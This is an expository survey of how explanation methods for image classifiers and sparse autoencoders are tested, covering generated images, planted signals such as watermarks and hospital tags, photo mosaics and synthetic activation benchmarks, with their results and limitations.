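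The edits are a rough form of intervention because removing a concept can also damage the object. One example removes "sphericity" from a golf ball. When the classifier's confidence drops after such an edit, it is hard to say whether the missing concept or the damaged object is responsible. Across all concepts, larger drops in the class probability still tended to go with larger drops in importance, with a rank correlation of 0.66.

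The prompts probably added content other than the concept. The template for objects asked for the object "in its natural setting", and a guitarist's natural setting generally includes a guitar. The class paired with "guitarist" was the electric guitar, so a high importance score might reflect the guitar rather than the person. Real photographs of guitarists have the same problem, which may be one reason the real and generated vectors agreed so well for this concept.

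These results seem less favourable than those of Kopf and colleagues, but the generated images had to meet different requirements in the two experiments. An output neuron for coffee mugs only has to respond more to generated mugs than to photographs of other things. A concept vector also depends on the lighting, style and typical background of the images, so it can change even when the classifier's prediction doesn't.

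### How far generated images are from real ones

Odunlami and colleagues tested newer generators. They had a vision-language model caption all 10,400 ImageNet training photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, then used the captions as prompts. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set, and HunyuanImage 3.0 recreated 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200. Because the content is matched this way, the generated images differ from the photographs mainly in appearance.

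Many of the generated images look photorealistic to people, but a trained network could tell them from the real photographs with almost perfect accuracy. If a perfect detector exists, the real and generated distributions do not overlap, and a classifier can behave completely differently on each. For example, it could use the detector to give the correct answer on every generated image and the opposite answer on every real one. No amount of testing on generated images would reveal this.

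The researchers trained such a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error was at most 0.5% on generated images and reached 99.25% on real ones. If the two kinds of image had overlapped substantially, the correct and inverted labels would have contradicted each other, and no network could have fitted both.

Odunlami and colleagues say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce this classifier. They trained 90 networks of many designs on generated images alone. Networks with a lower error on generated images tended to have a lower error on real ones. For Qwen-Image, a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation. Their theory doesn't explain this relationship, which they attribute to the kinds of solution that neural networks tend to learn.

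The experiment tests classifiers, but its worst case applies to explanations too. A network could use an animal's shape in generated images and the background in photographs. An explanation method could then describe the network perfectly on every generated image, and the tester would still not know what the network uses in photographs.

Odunlami and colleagues also prove that a guarantee is possible if neither the classifier's score nor the true label rule can change too abruptly. If a generated image has a score of 2, the decision boundary is 0, and the score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, the decision must be the same for any real image less than 0.5 units away. This guarantee doesn't extend to explanations based on gradients. The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope is $1 + \cos(100x)$, which varies between 0 and 2.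 Two nearly identical images can therefore have nearly the same score but very different gradients.

The encouraging result for the 90 ordinary networks is harder to extend to explanations. Odunlami and colleagues could compare the two errors because the real photographs had labels. Testing whether explanation methods that do well on generated images also do well on photographs would require the correct explanations for the photographs.

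## What is gained by planting known signals in real photographs?

To make semi-synthetic data, a tester adds one signal to real photographs, such as a pasted dog, a watermark or a blurred border, and decides how often it occurs with each label. Nobody can fully describe how a real photograph came about, but the tester only has to specify how the added signal relates to the label. The test keeps the textures, lighting and clutter of real images. However, the tester knows the role of only that one signal, and still has to establish that the network uses it.

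### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced a dataset of this kind called BAM. They cut objects such as dogs, birds and backpacks out of MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and pasted them at random positions onto scenes from another collection, MiniPlaces. They left out scenes that already contained one of the objects. The dataset has 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. Every image has an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

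Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the object gives no information about the scene, or the scene about the object. The object network had an accuracy of 91.1% on the test images and 93.1% when plain grey replaced the scene, but only 9.7%, which is chance, on scenes without objects. The scene network had an accuracy of 94.0% on the full images, 95.5% without the objects, and 9.8% on objects against grey.

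Yang and Kim claim only that the dog should get more attribution from the object network than from the scene network, not how much it should get from either. Their main measure, the model contrast score, is the average attribution on the object in the object network minus the average in the scene network. Grad-CAM and TCAV scored highest. TCAV estimates how much a user-chosen concept, such as "dog", contributes to a class.

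The comparison doesn't need an exact answer, but it discards some information. A method that gives the dog 0.9 in the object network and 0.5 in the scene network has a contrast of 0.4, and so does one that gives it 0.4 and 0. The second is surely better, because the dog carries no information about the scene. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list this reliance on comparisons between models as a limitation of BAM.

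Two further measures use one network at a time. In the first, an explanation of the scene network should give a pasted dog less attribution than the patch of scene it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this condition most often. Removing the dog is a cleaner intervention than the deletion test, because the tester can restore the original photograph instead of choosing a fill-in colour.

For the second measure, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's output was nearly the same with and without it. In over 80% of images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog much more attribution than the original patch. Yang and Kim count these as false positives, but an unchanged output can also mean that contributions cancel. If half of the dog's pixels raise a score by 5 and the other half lower it by 5, a heatmap that shows both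 halves is correct. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so the half that lowers the score would have disappeared from the heatmap.

### When two cues give the same answer

BAM also has a graded version, in which the dog appears in every bamboo forest and in zero to nine of the other scene classes. If the dog appears only in bamboo forests, it identifies them perfectly, and the more classes it appears in, the less it helps. Yang and Kim trained a scene network on each of the ten versions and measured how much accuracy on bamboo forests fell when they removed the dog. The drop was 14 to 21 percentage points when the dog appeared in one to six classes and practically zero when it appeared in seven or more, so the ten versions do not give ten clearly different levels of importance for the dog.

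Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, argue that a scene network never has to use the dog, because the bamboo identifies the class just as well. BAM's own results partly support this. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it lowered accuracy from 97% to 78%, so the network used the dog for some images but didn't need it for most. The objection does little to weaken the main comparison between the object and scene networks, where a network can't infer the object from the scene.

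It is much more damaging to a test that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly without an animal in the picture. They took this as evidence that it had learned the background, and considered a heatmap ideal if it covered the whole background and none of the animal.

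Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could be accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. A network like this has learned two cues, either of which is enough on its own, so a heatmap that highlights the dog may be right. Cutting the dog out of the background still leaves a hole with the dog's outline.

The scores from the 2020 test also depend heavily on the answer key. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with the key by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With the ideal key, most of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. A second key weights the background by the method's own heatmap of the same background without the animal. With that key, scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to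 the image, scored 0.075 with the ideal key and 0.98 with the second. Because the second key contains the method's own output, a high score shows mainly that the method treats the background the same way with and without an animal.

### Making the planted signal necessary

Zhou and colleagues designed their own test so that a network can't be accurate without the planted signal. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and worked mostly with pairs of species that networks confuse. The procedure has four steps:

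1. **Reassign the labels.** Each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other one. With $r = 0.5$, the label is a coin toss, and the bird says nothing about it.
2. **Add the signal.** Every image whose new label is positive gets the same kind of alteration: a blurred border, a darkened centre, a vertical stripe with shifted colours, a vertical stripe of noisy pixels, or a watermark.
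3. **Train a network and check its accuracy.** Without the alteration, no classifier can expect to be right more often than $\max(r, 1-r)$, so higher accuracy shows that the network uses it.
4. **Measure the attribution.** The score is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls on the region the alteration can affect.

A network could beat the limit by luck, but not by much. Each pair of species has 200 test images. When labels are assigned by coin toss, a network that ignores the alteration has about a 0.3% chance of getting 120 or more right, and practically no chance of getting 190.

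The region in the fourth step must include places where a signal could have appeared but didn't, because a missing signal can be evidence too, like the absent tetromino in XAI-TRIS. If positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom, a network can classify all of them by checking the top edge alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore score against the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any of the alterations could have changed, whatever the image's label. They point out that the two earlier tests counted only the alteration for the class in question, so they could reject correct heatmaps.

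They trained 100 networks with coin-toss labels, and 70 of them were more than 95% accurate. For these 70, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the joint region, but none of the five methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put it there. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random heatmap.

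The methods were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network defaults to "negative" unless it detects a watermark. LIME covers patches of the image, which can hide a watermark but can't add a missing one.

As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should rise too. In the tests, that share rose steadily only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP was also better at finding large watermarks than small ones, although people need the most help with the ones that are hard to see.

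Some of the attribution outside the joint region may be correct, however. Zhou and colleagues say that pixels there can't contribute to high accuracy, but this overlooks suppressor variables. It is easier to tell whether someone has darkened the centre of a photograph if you know how bright the rest is. The surroundings alone don't predict a coin-toss label, but a network can compare the centre with them, much as the doctor subtracts a patient's baseline. The same applies to shifted colours and blurred borders. A watermark is legible without this comparison, so a heatmap that misses it is harder to defend.

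In a further 120 training runs, Zhou and colleagues varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds became informative again. The correct share of attribution is then no longer a single number, but Shapley values set a minimum for it. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the altered region alone gives 1, and the rest of the image gives at most $r$. Averaged over the two orders of adding them, the region contributes at least

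$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5) + (1-r)\bigr] = \tfrac12(1.5-r).$$

The total gain is 0.5, so the region's share is at least $1.5 - r$. This minimum is 100% for coin-toss labels, but for $r = 0.8$ any share of at least 70% is acceptable. Many heatmaps fell below the minimum, including some from SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values. The minimum is a looser standard than it seems, because the calculation divides up the network's accuracy, while SHAP divides up the network's output for one image.

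### Several photographs in one image

Testers can also put several unaltered photographs side by side. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, paired a small photograph from one group of five ImageNet classes (acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream, gondola) with one from a second group of five (including baboon and payphone). The label is always the class of the picture from the first group. The second picture carries no information about the label because the tester chooses it independently.

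Yona and Greenfeld used the pairs to question the randomization check that Guided Backpropagation had failed. If a photograph contains a single centred object, a method may highlight that object for both a trained and an untrained network, so similar heatmaps don't necessarily show a flaw in the method. On the pairs, a network with random weights gave heatmaps that covered both pictures. After the network was trained to about 77% accuracy, the heatmaps from the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation covered only the relevant picture. Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example heatmaps and calculated no scores, so the test shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not how reliably it does so. In BAM's graded version, Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed and always showed the edges of the dog.

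*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) combines four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic. Two belong to a target class, such as "cat", and two to other classes. The explanation method being tested explains the network's score for the target class, and the Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs. Random heatmaps score 0.5 on average.

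The mosaic test uses an ordinary network trained on single photographs, and the tester alters only the test images. The tests with pasted objects, watermarks and image pairs all use networks trained on altered images. Each photograph keeps its original size within the mosaic, so unfamiliar pixels appear only where two photographs meet.

The table gives the average Focus scores for one architecture, ResNet-18, trained on four collections. Dashes mark combinations that Arias-Duart and colleagues didn't run because LIME is slow.

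| Method | Cats and dogs | Museum artworks | Indoor scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.97 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The tie for the highest score is particular to this network. On the older VGG16 trained on indoor scenes, Grad-CAM scored 0.82 and layer-wise relevance propagation 0.60. In a check on cats and dogs, replacing a trained VGG16's weights with random ones lowered Grad-CAM's score from 0.94 to 0.49, so the score depends on what the network has learned.

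SmoothGrad may score low even if it describes the network accurately, because slight changes to a picture of a dog can alter the cat score, just as changes to a picture of a cat can. Arias-Duart and colleagues instead suggest that the low scores come from gradients that are saturated or change abruptly. In either case, SmoothGrad is a poor way to find out which picture contains the cat.

The answer key for the mosaics assumes that evidence for a class occurs mostly in photographs of that class. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM highlighted the round patch on an iguana's jowl, which looks like the eyespots on a peacock's tail, and the Focus score was 0.49. If the network mistakes the patch for an eyespot, the heatmap is correct and the error is in the answer key. Arias-Duart and colleagues search low-scoring mosaics for such confusions, but this works only if one already trusts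 the explanation method.

The key is also very coarse, because it marks which photographs should be highlighted but not which part of them. A heatmap of the grass around a cat therefore scores as well as one of the cat. This favors Grad-CAM, whose blurry heatmaps lose points in tests with small shapes. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends the test with metrics that also count negative attributions, and uses an approach from psychological testing to check whether the metrics are suitable, but the key remains just as coarse.

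### Shortcuts planted in medical images

Hospitals sometimes stamp X-rays with a tag, and if one hospital treats more serious cases, a network may learn to rely on that hospital's tag instead of the bones. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted three such shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each tied to one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

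Unlike the 2020 test, this one checks the network by intervention. The researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the network switched its answer to the marked class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

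They then ran both kinds of network on images with the tag and compared the heatmaps with a key that contains only the tag. A useful method's heatmaps should match this key closely for the spurious network and poorly for the normal one. The table gives the average structural similarity.

| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
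| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backpropagation matches the key best for the spurious networks, but it also scores highest for the normal networks. This is to be expected of a method that highlights edges, because printed letters have sharp edges. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag-only key better when the network ignored the tag (0.71) than when it relied on it. Someone who saw only the 0.71 might think that the method had found the shortcut.

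None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew to look for it. If the user has only images without the tag, a heatmap can't highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can help confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspects, but are ineffective for discovering an unknown one.

They also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a network that classifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a spurious network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV, or a list of the most influential training images. When participants knew about possible shortcuts, the rating with TCAV fell to 2, and the others stayed the same. TCAV users have to name the concept to test, so the method suits people who already have a suspicion.

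An answer key that counts only the tag as correct is still stricter than the intervention justifies. If adding a tag changes the model's answer in 90% of images, the tag usually outweighs the bones, but the bones may still affect the score. A heatmap that gives the bones a little attribution could be correct.

Artificial disease is a more natural signal to plant than a tag, because a doctor would want the network to use it. In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) added artificial lesions to real brain scans. The lesions imitate white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that doctors look for. The researchers used them to study whether what a network learned before training on the task affects how well its decisions can be explained.

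According to a 2023 preprint, explanations were better when the network classified more accurately. Among equally accurate networks, those first trained on brain scans led to better explanations than those first trained on general images, for every explanation method tested. For networks first trained on general images, explanation quality also fell quickly as accuracy fell. A ranking of explanation methods on lesions therefore depends partly on the networks used.

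Lesions have a weakness as a test of explanations. They are bright spots with definite outlines, so a method can find them without using anything the network has learned. This may be why edge detectors did better than some explanation methods in the brain-scan test by Gjølbye and colleagues.

### What remains unknown in the rest of the photograph

Planting a signal establishes the role of that signal but not of the other pixels. Zhou and colleagues get a precise answer only by making the birds irrelevant to the label. When the birds matter, as they would in a real classifier, the answer becomes a range, and the design doesn't show which feathers or beaks should receive the remaining attribution. In BAM, the object network must use the dog, but nobody knows whether it uses the ears, the fur or the legs.

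Planting can also add signals that the tester didn't intend. A pasted dog has a hard outline and lighting that doesn't match the scene. In BAM's main version, every image contains a pasted object, so the presence of an outline doesn't help predict either label, though it may help the network locate the object. In the graded version with dogs only in bamboo forests, the network could learn to detect pasting instead of dogs. A heatmap highlighting the dog's outline would then be correct, but the tester would probably take it as evidence that the network recognizes dogs.

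Schuessler and colleagues add that BAM's pictures look artificial, which removes the main advantage of photographs in studies with people. They also say that a dog in a bamboo forest may confuse participants. Zhou and colleagues propose using learned generators to add more realistic features. That would hide the seams, but the generator might also change other things, and then the tester would no longer know exactly what had been planted.

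Planted signals are also simpler than what networks learn from photographs. A watermark or tag sits in one place and determines the label by itself. A network that recognizes dogs in ordinary photographs may combine a snout, a texture and a leash, none of which is sufficient alone and each of which other cues can replace. To plant such a combination, the tester would have to specify how the cues depend on one another and on the rest of the scene, which is the part of the generative model that using real photographs was supposed to make unnecessary.

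Zhou and colleagues recommend that anyone who plans to explain a real network first plant a known signal in the training data, train a network that has to use it, and check whether the chosen method finds it. This test can rule out a method with little effort, using the developer's own kind of images. However, it uses a different network from the one the developer wants to explain, and it doesn't cover shortcuts that nobody thought to plant, which are the ones worth worrying about.

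## Can the image problem be avoided by simulating a network's internal activations?

A typical vision transformer represents each patch of an image by an activation vector, a list of, say, 768 numbers that changes from layer to layer. Some interpretability methods explain these vectors instead of the pixels, by splitting each vector into parts meant to represent single concepts. A tester can test such a method without images by choosing a set of directions, adding a few of them together at random strengths to make each activation vector, and checking whether the method recovers the directions.

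A tester who simulates activations generates only vectors of the kind a network might produce, and so doesn't have to specify which scenes occur, how light turns them into pixels, or what defines a dog. There is also no network whose behaviour could differ from what the tester intended, a risk that others removed by setting a network's weights by hand.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

The method under test is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions taken from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $a$, it computes

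$$f = \sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $f$ are the latents, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, and $\hat a$ is the reconstruction of $a$. Training reduces the squared difference between $a$ and $\hat a$, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active latents (L0) low. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a latent and give it a label, such as "striped fur".

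SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each feature (here, a concept rather than a pixel) as a direction in activation space. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. At most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another in 768 dimensions, but two random directions have a typical cosine of only $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, so many thousands of directions can fit with little overlap.

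### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows why a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right directions. Suppose that a network has two dimensions and three features:

$$A = (0.8, 0.6), \qquad B = (0.6, 0.8), \qquad C \approx (0.707, 0.707).$$

In one sample, A and B are both active at strength 5, so the activation vector is $(4,3) + (3,4) = (7,7)$.

An SAE with latents along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ reconstructs this vector perfectly, with both latents at 7. It also reconstructs every other sample perfectly with only two active latents, because the features have only positive coordinates and the encoder can copy each sample's coordinates. Yet neither latent has a cosine above 0.8 with any true feature.

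A preference for sparse solutions helps, but not enough. The wrong latents have a total activation of 14, compared with 10 for the true answer, so a penalty on total activation would favour the true answer over them. But C alone, at strength 9.9, also gives $(7,7)$. Even an SAE that had learned all three directions correctly would do better on sparsity by using only C, which wasn't active.

Three features in two dimensions overlap much more than features in a wide network would. But *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) finds the same problem in the opposite case, where features are so rare that they almost never occur together. If an SAE has more latents than there are features, many solutions give zero error, and some contain none of the true directions. This resembles the identifiability problem for the hidden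 factors of a learned generator.

Training can also stop at a poor solution. In an example by Tang and colleagues, the features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. One latent responds to both and outputs $(0.5, 0.5)$ each time, while a second latent never fires. The gradient there is zero, so training stays at this solution, although a perfect one exists.

### A large synthetic benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, scale the idea up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their generator makes each activation vector in four steps:

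1. **Draw correlated numbers.** A Gaussian copula draws one normally distributed number per feature, with correlations between them. A feature fires if its number exceeds $\tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the rate at which it should fire. The threshold is 0.25 for a feature with a rate of 40% and 3.29 for one with a rate of 1 in 2,000.
2. **Apply the hierarchy.** A child feature stays on only if its parent fires, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". At most one child of the same parent can fire at a time.
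3. **Choose the strengths.** Active features get strengths averaging between 4 and 5, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. **Add everything up.** The vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a small constant.

The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for a total of 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features have no parent. On average, 34 features fire at once.

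The copula lets features fire together without changing how often each one fires. A full table of correlations would have 134 million entries, so the generator builds them from 25 shared factors. At the standard settings, the typical correlation between two of the underlying numbers works out to only about 0.05, so the hierarchy creates most of the strong dependence.

The benchmark scores recovery and classification separately. For recovery, it pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then reports the average cosine, ignoring signs. Random directions would score about 0.15. For classification, it treats each latent as a detector for the feature its direction matches best and calculates the F1 score.

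Classification is difficult even with the right directions. The activation vectors typically have length 28, so their component along an unrelated direction is about $28/\sqrt{768} \approx 1$. If a feature has strength 4.5, a threshold at half that strength would be wrong for about 1.2% of the samples in which the feature is absent. For a feature that fires once in 2,000 samples, this means about 25 false alarms for every correct detection. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses weak firings.

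### Good features or good reconstructions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents and an L0 between 15 and 45:

- **Standard L1** penalizes the total activation of the latents.
- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each latent.
- **BatchTopK** keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of samples.
- **Matryoshka** works like BatchTopK, but the first 128 latents must also reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first 512 and the first 2,048.
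- **Matching Pursuit** picks latents one at a time. It takes the direction that best matches the input, subtracts that part, and repeats the process on the remainder.

Matryoshka SAEs scored best on recovery and classification but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but scored poorly on the other two measures. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.

The hierarchy suggests why Matryoshka SAEs might do well. Every golden retriever is a dog, so an ordinary SAE can represent retrievers with one latent whose direction is the sum of the "dog" and "golden retriever" features, without activating its "dog" latent. This, called feature absorption, gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent, but the "dog" latent no longer detects every dog. If the two features are perpendicular and equally strong, the combined latent has a cosine similarity of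 only 0.71 with "golden retriever". The first 128 latents of a Matryoshka SAE are too few to cover every breed, so the "dog" latent has to fire for retrievers as well.

Matching Pursuit makes the mistake in the small example. Given $(7,7)$ and the three correct directions, it picks C first because C's match is 9.9, compared with 9.8 for A or B. C alone reconstructs the input perfectly, even though it is the wrong explanation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536, more overlap between features improved Matching Pursuit's reconstructions but lowered its recovery and F1 scores.

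The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was available in the activations. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because each regression had a threshold chosen to maximize its F1, while an SAE latent counts as firing whenever it is above zero.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their results do show a problem with the SAEs, because the synthetic data satisfy the hypothesis by construction. But the hypothesis could also be wrong for real networks, in which case a better SAE would still fail.

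### High scores with almost no features found

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler but more crowded generator, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, about 20 at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the true number of features and the average number active at once.

When all features fired equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% or more of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. When firing rates varied widely, as they probably do in real networks, the three SAEs explained about 71% of the variance and recovered 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among those that fired most often.

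A rough calculation suggests how this is possible. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for about an eighth of the vector's squared length. Repeatedly picking the direction closest to what remains of the vector would explain nearly three quarters of the variance after ten picks, even if none of the directions matched a true feature.

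The plain TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every sample, was an exception. It recovered 99.9% of the features when they fired equally often, so the task was solvable at least in this simpler form. When the features fired at different rates, it recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit on latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

The difficulty of these tests depends on how many features are active and how many dimensions they share. If $k$ random directions of equal strength are active in $D$ dimensions, they create noise of about $\sqrt{k/D}$ times that strength along any other direction. The table applies this estimate to three benchmarks, including one by Tang and colleagues.

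| Benchmark | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Noise relative to a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | about 10 | 11% |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 21% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 45% |

In the easiest of these settings, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs all recovered about 84% of the features, even though Tang and colleagues required a cosine similarity above 0.95 to count a feature as recovered. The standard L1 and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. JumpReLU did well on SynthSAEBench, so its failure here is hard to explain unless training settings matter as much as architecture.

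Another comparison suggests that the ranking of architectures can depend on how they were trained, even when the true features are known and each score is exact. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst, with average cosines of 0.644 and 0.309 at an L0 of 20. Matryoshka had done best in the benchmark's own results, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups measured recovery differently, and SynthSAEBench had modified Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of latents that rarely fire.

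### Nearly random directions in a real network

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from the language model Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. With JumpReLU SAEs, this constrained version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. With BatchTopK SAEs, the constrained version's latents were nearly as easy to describe in words as the ordinary one's (0.88 against 0.90), and it did as well at changing specific facts in the language model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

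The restriction still allows a vector to align substantially with a true feature. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, whereas unrelated directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31. Across the random versions, the ordinary SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on finding concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts. The experiment shows that common metrics separate ordinary from partly random SAEs poorly, but it doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present it as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs.

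### Do the common metrics track the truth?

Researchers judge SAEs trained on real networks mostly by SAEBench, a collection of indirect metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used SynthSAEBench to check three of these metrics. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and built one perfect SAE, whose latents are the 4,096 most frequent true features, then tested all 36 on synthetic versions of the usual tasks.

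Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few chosen latents and measures how well they predict an attribute. In the synthetic version, the attribute might be whether feature 1,347 is firing. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most closely tied to one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two attributes always occur together, removes the latents tied to the unwanted attribute, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

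The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the true recovery score. The three columns stand for 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 latents for the other two metrics.

| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks recovery reasonably well. But with 16 latents, nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting single features, even though their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP has practically no correlation with recovery at its standard setting of 10 latents. SCR does better at 10 latents but ranks the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, SCR tends to score worse SAEs higher.

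One likely reason for SCR's failure is that a perfect SAE has a single latent for the unwanted feature, so removing ten latents also removes nine unrelated ones. In a worse SAE, the unwanted feature may be spread over several latents, so removing ten helps more.

Chanin found a related problem on Gemma-2-2B, where no true features are available. With 500 latents, both TPP and SCR scores fell during training, as if the SAEs were getting worse.

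These findings depend partly on the generator. When Chanin changed its settings, SCR's correlation with recovery at 10 latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Nobody knows which settings resemble a real network, so nobody can tell which correlation would apply to one. The perfect SAE's low rank is harder to attribute to the generator's settings.

Two other popular metrics can't be tested this way. In one, a language model describes a latent in words, and the other measures whether changing latents changes specific facts in a model's output. A simulated feature, such as feature 1,347, has no meaning to describe and doesn't belong to a model that states facts. So a synthetic test can't show whether "striped fur" is a good label for a latent in a vision network.

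### Realistic activations instead of realistic images

Generating activations directly avoids the need to model photographs, but it requires a model of what goes on inside a network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features, or how strongly real features overlap, correlate or form hierarchies. They add that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include.

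The linear assumption may be wrong for some concepts. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so each day is a position in a plane rather than a strength along one direction. An SAE might split the circle into several latents, and a benchmark made only of single directions couldn't reveal this mistake.

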